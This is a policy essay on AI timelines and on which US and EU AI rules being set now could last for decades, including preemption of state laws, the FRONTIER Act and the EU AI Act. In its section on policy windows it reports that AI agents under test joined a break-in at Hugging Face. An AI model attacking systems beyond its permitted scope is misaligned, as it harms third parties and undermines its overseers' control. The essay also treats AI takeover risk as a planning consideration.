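The argument from growing knowledge has gaps too. Mogensen notes that MacAskill mostly compares the present with earlier periods, and says little about whether people in those periods were more influential than their predecessors. The returns from investing may also have risen over the centuries. If they rose as fast as the returns from spending, the trend is no reason to wait.

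### An update with numbers

Suppose that one decade in the next 10,000 years will matter more than any other, and that a person has no idea which. There are 1,000 decades, so the prior probability that it is the present one is 1 in 1,000. The person then learns how fast AI is advancing and hears the arguments that AI could determine who holds power. Suppose the chance of seeing evidence this persuasive is 40% in the decisive decade but only 0.2% in any other. The evidence is then 200 times as likely if the present decade is the decisive one.

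The odds begin at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 200 gives 200 to 999, which is a probability of 200/1,199, or about 1 in 6.

| Prior | After evidence 3 times likelier if the claim is true | After evidence 200 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 7 | 10 in 11 |

The same evidence leaves one person almost certain that the claim is false and another fairly confident that it is true. The answer also depends on how often persuasive evidence appears in ordinary decades. If that happens 2% of the time instead of 0.2%, the factor drops from 200 to 20 and the probability drops from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 50. Nobody has measured this false-alarm rate, although many people in the past have thought their own time was uniquely important.

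MacAskill now gives the evidence more weight. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said he had been informally comparing predictions that extend broad historical trends with predictions based on the mechanisms behind a particular change, such as the exponential spread of a virus. He thought the second kind had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, do not share many of his current views. Because his comparison was informal, he may also have remembered the successes better than the failures.

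He gave a more concrete reason for thinking that the next five to ten years are special. Companies are speeding up AI progress by raising their spending very quickly, but they cannot keep raising it at this rate for long. Spending that began at 1% of the economy and doubled every year would exceed the whole economy within seven years. If AI does not reach human level before the growth in spending slows, later progress will probably be slower too.

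### How much a claim about decades requires

Winter's claim could be true of the 2020s, the 1940s and the 2060s alike, so it does not require this period to be the most influential ever. Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC, urged his king to conquer the other states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes him as an example of how people exaggerate the importance of their own time. But Qin did unify China, and Li Si could have been right that the decision would matter for decades even if he was wrong about the 10,000 ages.

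If one decade in ten contains decisions that change how people live for decades, the prior for Winter's claim is 1 in 10. Evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a Bayes factor of 3) would raise the probability to 1 in 4, and a Bayes factor of 20 would raise it to about 70%. That prior is a guess, but accepting a claim that many periods can satisfy never requires a Bayes factor in the millions.

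Whether work is urgent depends on how the present compares with the near future only. MacAskill argues that even if the present is enormously influential, people should save their resources for a later time that is more influential. It would be useful for a legal researcher to know whether 2040 will matter more than 2027, but they don't need to know whether the year 5000 will.

### When transformative AI might arrive

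Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different things. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters and published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

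| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests that includes a Turing test and a maths exam | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General" AI: a harder set of tests that includes assembling a model car | 2032 |
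| Ord | Early 2026 | AI could take over the world if its goals were bad, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

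The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that such AI will exist before 2100, so their date would be later still without the condition in the table. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters disagree less about when AI will arrive than their single-date predictions suggest. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050, even though he is known for expecting AI very soon. Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a hundred years away.

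Progress on tests is easier to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that take skilled people a known time, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. In spring 2026 the best model it had measured reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

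Task length would have to double seven times to go from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours. That would happen in the second half of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in 2030 if each takes seven. But a model that completes a well-defined task half the time may not be able to do the job of someone who spends a year on a messy one. The trend makes the earlier forecasts more credible, although it doesn't establish when AI will transform society.

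If the decisive years are 2027 to 2030, governments will mostly face them with laws that already exist or are in draft. A law passed today has an 86% chance of still mattering in three years, assuming a 5% chance each year that it becomes moot. If the decisive years are the 2040s, that chance falls to about 40% after 18 years, and legislatures will have had many opportunities to revise the law. An early law would then matter mainly through the institutions and companies that grew up around it.

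However, AI arriving early would not necessarily make today's work more valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It separates work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover from work that improves the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing a coup that uses AI. The value of the second kind is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose a law against AI-assisted coups would improve a future without a takeover by 10 units. The law is worth 6 units if AI arrives early and the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60%, but 8.5 units if AI arrives late and the chance is 85%.

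MacAskill and his co-author expect that chance to be higher if AI arrives later, because society will have had longer to prepare. In what they call a rough note, they tentatively conclude that the second kind of work, which includes much of AI law, matters most if AI is more than ten years away, and that people who can start work on takeover risk immediately have the most leverage if it comes sooner. Forethought also warns that some work for the later scenarios has to begin now.

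### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a few decisive years. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They still consider AI important and expect it to change most kinds of work eventually.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to use those products well. The last step depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until the owners redesigned the building and reorganised the work. Passing a bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job. Where mistakes can kill people, developers are slow to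 get the feedback they need to make a product reliable. Self-driving cars, for example, needed many years of testing on real roads after the first impressive demonstrations.

If this is right, governments will see many harms while they are still small and will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. They would strengthen computer security, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and build expertise within government. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, which would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards. An early mistake would do less damage under their approach, because no single rule would have to be right.

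Some evidence from 2026 supports the view that AI's use lags behind its capability. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that AI does not have to spread through the economy to become dangerous. If a company uses AI to automate its own research, capabilities could grow very fast inside that company while hospitals and law firms are still testing the previous year's product. The two sides compared their views in a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They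 also agreed that governments should build the capacity to track AI development and should watch for a secret surge in capabilities.

MacAskill, too, expects institutions to change slowly, but he thinks AI could advance quickly anyway. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he considers what would happen if a century of technological progress took place in ten years. At that pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to little more than one day. During a delay as long as the EU's over gene editing, technology would advance as much as it does in more than 70 years at the present rate.

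The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much AI research can speed up inside companies before they need the rest of society. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the coming years are less unusual, but decisions made in them could still last for decades. Slow change makes laws less likely to become obsolete, and people may not use the chances they have to correct a policy. Most of the referendum results Freitas-Groff studied stood, even though there were decades in which to reverse them.

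### Signs of an open policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy windows open when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics favours action.

The risks of AI drew more political attention in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A US senator then opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). In October, the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI.

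In September 2026, OpenAI called for binding regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies and for cooperation on the speed of development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. These statements make regulation easier to propose, but a large company may also prefer one national law to many state laws, and can afford compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals.

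The White House has resisted binding rules. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could make a later law easier to pass, or it could let politicians say they have already dealt with the problem. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window is only partly open in Washington, although state legislatures can still act.

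Attention could fade, as it usually does after a referendum, or new incidents could renew it. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI can by itself provoke upheaval and redirect the technology, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. This theory, supported by historical analogies, implies that a policy window could open before the technology arrives, and perhaps close if people lose faith in the predictions. Ord worries that this will happen when 2027 passes, because many people took the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* for a firm prediction.

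The next US presidential term begins in January 2029. If the federal government passes no binding AI rules before then, Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before such rules exist. Ord's forecast implies a roughly 10% chance for transformative AI, as he defines it.

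## Rules for AI developers now being set in the United States and the European Union

By December 2026 the US Congress had not passed a binding law for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed such laws. Most of these rules are unsettled or new enough for legislators to change without much difficulty.

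Four questions help to pick out the decisions that might matter for decades:

- Could the decision go either way?
- How hard would it be to reverse?
- What investments and interests would grow around it?
- How much depends on it?

The first question is about contingency, the middle two are about persistence, and the last is about significance. The answers are judgements, since nobody has measured these three things for AI law.

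### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most laws about AI for ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The size of that majority exaggerates the Senate's opposition to a moratorium. Two days earlier, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version, and opposition became nearly unanimous only after Blackburn abandoned the deal. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill by a single vote on the same day it removed the moratorium. If Blackburn had kept to the agreement, some kind of moratorium might well have become law.

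Winter and Bullock think broad federal preemption of state AI laws would have been very hard to undo. Only 27 federal bills became law in 2023, so they expect that Congress would be unlikely to reverse preemption or to follow it soon with substantial federal rules. States would lose the power to regulate AI, and no other regulator would replace them.

Winter and Bullock want the federal government to take the lead eventually, and they call the state laws a second-best option. But they object to displacing those laws before Congress has decided how to treat AI. In the past, they write, Congress decided how to treat a new technology before it displaced state laws. It can also decide to regulate less, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978.

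An older law supports their first prediction, though it is also a partial precedent for the moratorium. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. Congress kept renewing a ban that would otherwise have expired, so an expiry date is a weak safeguard when a large industry wants preemption to continue.

Winter and Bullock's second prediction depends partly on bargaining. Developers want preemption, and legislators can offer it in exchange for safety rules. In 2025, Congress would have granted preemption without getting anything in return. But the prediction looks somewhat weaker now than when they published it in April 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres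 strongly influenced their choice.

### Pressure without a federal law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the aim was to protect innovation from the cost of complying with varying state laws.

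A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this point against each federal move to override state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws either.

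States have revised their AI laws without waiting for courts to rule on them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The federal lawsuit may not have been decisive, because Colorado businesses had opposed the original law from the start and legislators had already postponed it once.

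The federal role is clearer in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary. He plans to bring the bill back.

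The next president could revoke the order in a day, but its effects could still last. Revoking it would not restore the duties Colorado dropped or pass the bill Utah rejected. Supporters would have to win new votes in both states, and the referendum evidence suggests that they often won't.

### The federal bills of 2026

Congress returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte accepted audits and reporting duties for frontier developers, while Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

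In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget, and the power to license auditors. But Bullock thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good, because its ban on state laws would probably reach much further than it seemed to.

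Bullock based this on how courts have treated similar bans. Federal law stops states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs instead. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the sales ban too, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state might be unable to enforce a child-safety rule for chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

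He worried even more about future state laws. He thought states would probably pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029, as the risks grew and became harder to deny. If preemption blocked those laws and Congress did not act again, the country could be left indefinitely with a framework designed for the AI of 2026.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

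| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and undergo a yearly audit |
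| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk existed. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

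Officials now have to improvise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock expects more such decisions if Congress does nothing.

The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set terms for their own AI purchases.

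In November Trahan outlined a version that would make federal law a floor. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while one state allowed 3 days and another 30, a federal ceiling would override both state deadlines. With a floor, only the 3-day deadline would still apply. Some comparisons would be harder. If the 3-day rule covered only fatal incidents, for example, a court or an agency would have to decide which law was more protective.

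The outcome is still uncertain. By September, the bill had not moved beyond referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. However, opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 supporters. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Supporters of a floor will therefore need Republican votes.

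If either version passes, it will be hard to undo, because veto players can block changes and auditors and developers will have built their work around it. A floor would at least let states respond to new risks while the law remains in place.

### The argument for one national standard

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say a single standard would spare developers from having to comply with differing state regulations. One sponsor, Scott Peters, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

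Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has complained that online safety laws can require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States might also define AI products differently from one another. Schruers thinks small companies would suffer most and might leave the states with the toughest rules.

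CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, so over 90% of the savings would disappear if state laws do not slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

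The same analysis counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most do not tell frontier developers how to manage catastrophic risk. The three state laws that do so have substantially identical transparency rules, so the patchwork of state rules that the FRONTIER Act would replace is still small.

A better argument for federal regulation is that the federal government can do things states cannot. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no state agency express power to write detailed rules for auditors. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of those who approved everything. This is a strong reason for federal regulation, but Congress could act on it without forbidding stricter state laws.

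The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, fears that a federal law could require little more than basic disclosures while preventing states from going further. Such a law would make the industry's behaviour look legitimate and put the country on "a dangerous trajectory of inaction". Weak federal rules on cigarettes similarly displaced stronger state ones.

The FRONTIER Act includes audits and emergency powers, so it would do more than AI Now describes. As introduced, though, it shares the feature that worries the institute most. Fiefia objects even to temporary preemption, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 512-fold in three years, or about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months.

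### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

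The accord does not change much on its own, because nobody can enforce its promises and several signatories were already doing much of what they promised.

The accord could have more influence as a basis for later rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories' statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If Congress later wanted to pass an audit law quickly, it might well start from those standards.

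Winter and Bullock explain that the state laws essentially required frontier developers to publish documents they were already writing voluntarily. The companies' earlier choices about what to include therefore became the starting point for binding law. Given this precedent, the meetings under the accord could matter more than the ceremony, though they will attract much less attention.

Trump also ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which gives it until about 1 February 2027.

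### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every developer covered by the law must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with such risks.

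New York's RAISE Act has transparency rules similar to those in SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Unlike SB 53, it gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules.

That power could matter in practice. Bullock complains that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and California cannot realistically make it publish a better one. New York could try, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee California software companies as closely as the federal Commerce Department could.

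Illinois's SB 315 has much the same transparency rules and also requires independent audits. Auditors must be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but frontier AI auditing is so new that few such standards exist.

SB 813, a California bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state license private organisations to certify AI systems and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. In July 2026, Bullock did not include it among the enacted state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private assessors, though Trahan's summary does not mention any protection from lawsuits.

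Parts of these laws already appear in proposed federal legislation. Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the June draft repeated SB 53 almost word for word. The FRONTIER Act also shares SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe, which are about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If Congress passes the bill with a ceiling, SB 53 could lose much of its legal force in California even as its wording applies nationwide.

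The template would probably look different if Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 53. Congress could still have copied the companies' voluntary plans, but it would have had to settle more of the definitions and deadlines itself. States can therefore influence federal law even if it preempts their own laws. State laws are also easier to amend than a federal statute, at least where one party controls the legislature and the governorship.

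### How a number in a statute ages

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. That threshold might have excluded some leading models, though it seemed reasonable when legislators passed the bill that summer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and competed with the best models then available. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model.

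That is about one seventeenth of the threshold. The figure understates the model's cost to DeepSeek because it leaves out research and earlier experiments. Even so, Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency with the power to define a covered model could have acted much faster.

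An earlier version of the bill left more to regulators. Legislators probably added the fixed amount to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. A flexible definition gives up some of that certainty. It also leaves an important decision to unelected officials, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress may delegate such decisions.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has been more durable. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to determine which developers had to report to the government. That order is no longer in force, but the same number appears in SB 53, in Utah's failed bill and in the FRONTIER Act, because each new drafter found it convenient to use a figure that others already knew.

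It would also miss DeepSeek, whose base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual method of estimation, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds, which would exempt more developers. The summary does not mention a power to lower them, which would be needed to cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

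Congress may soon repeat the choice in SB 1047. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

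The bill's other definitions also leave gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department might therefore be unable to use its shutdown power in a case like the one that prompted the bill.

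### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document how they built a model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

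The Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific steps. Developers of the riskiest models write a safety framework, then a report showing how each model complies with it. Winter and Bullock note that these documents must contain much more than the American state laws require. Some of the documents go to the European AI Office, which regulates these models, and the public may never see them.

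The European Union nearly did not adopt binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for these models, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for governing them through codes of conduct, and negotiators did not agree on binding duties until that December.

Parts of the Act have proved easy to change. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the resulting law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new start dates as December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

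Companies that had already spent money preparing for the original date might have had a reason to oppose the delay, but any opposition from them didn't stop it. This is some evidence against the idea that rules quickly lead people to defend them, at least before the rules take effect.

The EU AI Act's definitions are harder to change than its dates. Winter and Bullock quote a criticism that the Act lets officials amend its annexes and procedures while its "core definitional frameworks remain frozen". The Commission can raise or lower the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law, and can designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk. It could therefore have dealt with a model like DeepSeek's more easily than California could have under SB 1047. But it cannot decide that the rules should apply to companies instead of models.

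Suppose a company sells an AI service that combines twenty small models, none of which is dangerous by itself. Regulators applying a law about models would examine each one separately, but a law about companies could let them examine the whole service. The focus on models has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one. In July 2025 the Commission suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a company becomes the developer of a new model if modifying an existing one takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This guidance helps, but the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

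After the court applied an old definition to gene editing in 2018, the EU took more than seven years to agree on a change. The Omnibus took eight months, but it mostly gave companies more time, which is much easier to agree on than what the law should cover.

### Testing the Brussels effect

The EU's rules would matter more if they spread. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to regulate markets beyond its borders. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two, and other governments may copy EU laws. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung studied the draft AI Act in 2022 and expected both to happen with parts of it.

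The effect should be strongest for rules about training, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world and cannot easily follow different rules for Europeans and Americans. If it tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the AI Office, users elsewhere benefit from the same test. The effect should be weaker for disclosure rules, because a company can send a detailed report to Brussels and publish a short one in California. xAI signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, yet Bullock found its Californian plan sparse. Meta declined to sign any of the Code, and in 2024 it withheld some of its models from Europe.

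Other governments have copied the EU's rules less than the theory might suggest. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, does single out "high-impact" systems much as the EU singles out high-risk ones. Colorado's 2024 law also resembled the EU's approach, but the state has since replaced it, and the EU has postponed its own rules for high-risk systems.

American frontier laws require safety frameworks, as the EU's Code of Practice does, but the American requirement probably did not come from Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI published such frameworks in 2023, and a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have made them compulsory. The Commission published the final Code in 2025. New York, Illinois and the drafters in Congress then followed California's wording. The evidence so far suggests that California has influenced American frontier law more than the EU has. The EU's main influence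 is probably on the testing and documentation developers do before releasing a model anywhere.

### Results of the test

Of the decisions still open in December 2026, whether US federal law should set a maximum or a minimum for state AI rules ranks highest on the four questions combined. Whether to move the EU's deadlines ranks lowest, because the EU has already shown that it can easily change them.

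| Decision and status in December 2026 | Could it go either way? | How hard is reversal? | What grows around it? | How much depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad moratorium on state AI laws: the Senate removed it in 2025 | Yes in 2025, less so with the new Congress | Very hard | An industry used to having no state rules | A great deal, if no federal rules follow |
| Executive Order 14365: in force | Yes, the next president can revoke it | Easy, but state laws dropped under pressure may not return | Little | A moderate amount |
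| Ceiling or floor in the FRONTIER Act: sponsor rewriting the bill | Yes | Hard | Auditors, licensed assessors and compliance departments | A great deal, including whether states can respond to new risks |
| White House accord: signed and voluntary | Yes, Congress may or may not turn it into law | Easy | Audit practices and shared industry standards | Little now, more if a law copies it |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: enacted | Yes, Congress may displace them | Moderately hard for the states | Published safety plans and outside audits | A moderate amount, mostly as a national template |
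| Size thresholds in US bills: still in draft | Yes | Hard if only Congress can lower them | Developers plan their models around them | Potentially a great deal, if cheap models become dangerous |
| EU definitions for general-purpose models: in force | Only if the EU reopens the Act | Hard | Compliance work, guidance and eventually court rulings | A moderate amount, more if AI stops coming as single models |
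| EU deadlines for high-risk AI: postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes | Easy | Little so far | A modest amount |

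## Decisions about state power, AI agents and new resources

Rules for frontier developers don't settle what governments may do with AI, whether an AI system can own property or go to court, which countries may build the most capable systems, or who may take resources in space. Legislators and journalists give these questions much less attention than they give audits and incident reports, but some writers expect the answers to matter more because they affect who holds power.

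### Replacing officials who can refuse

US presidents rely on other people to carry out their orders. Those people can delay, misread or refuse an order, and no president can supervise all of the nearly three million employees of the executive branch. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, argues that AI could remove this limit. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, under which the US Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. The Supreme Court has moved towards that theory, but Rozenshtein thinks practical limits have always restrained presidents more than constitutional ones.

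He describes how a government could overcome the practical limits with roughly current technology. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. The model would then check every memo and draft decision and flag anything the president would probably dislike. Presidents normally have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could predict the president's opinion even on wetland permits or organic food labels. Staff would occasionally show the president a few of the model's decisions and correct its mistakes. In a crude forerunner of this system, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used an AI model in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs.

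Rozenshtein also expects AI to let a president do more with that control. AI-driven attacks could justify emergency powers, and the surveillance systems that agencies set up for a 48-hour crisis could stay in use afterwards. The government could send each voter a different message at almost no cost. A military AI could answer a cyberattack within minutes, before the president or Congress knew about it.

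AI could make enforcement much harsher without any change in the law. Suppose Congress sets a fine of $5,000 for an offence that officials detect 2% of the time, so the expected penalty is $100. If AI detects every offence, the expected penalty rises to $5,000, fifty times what Congress intended.

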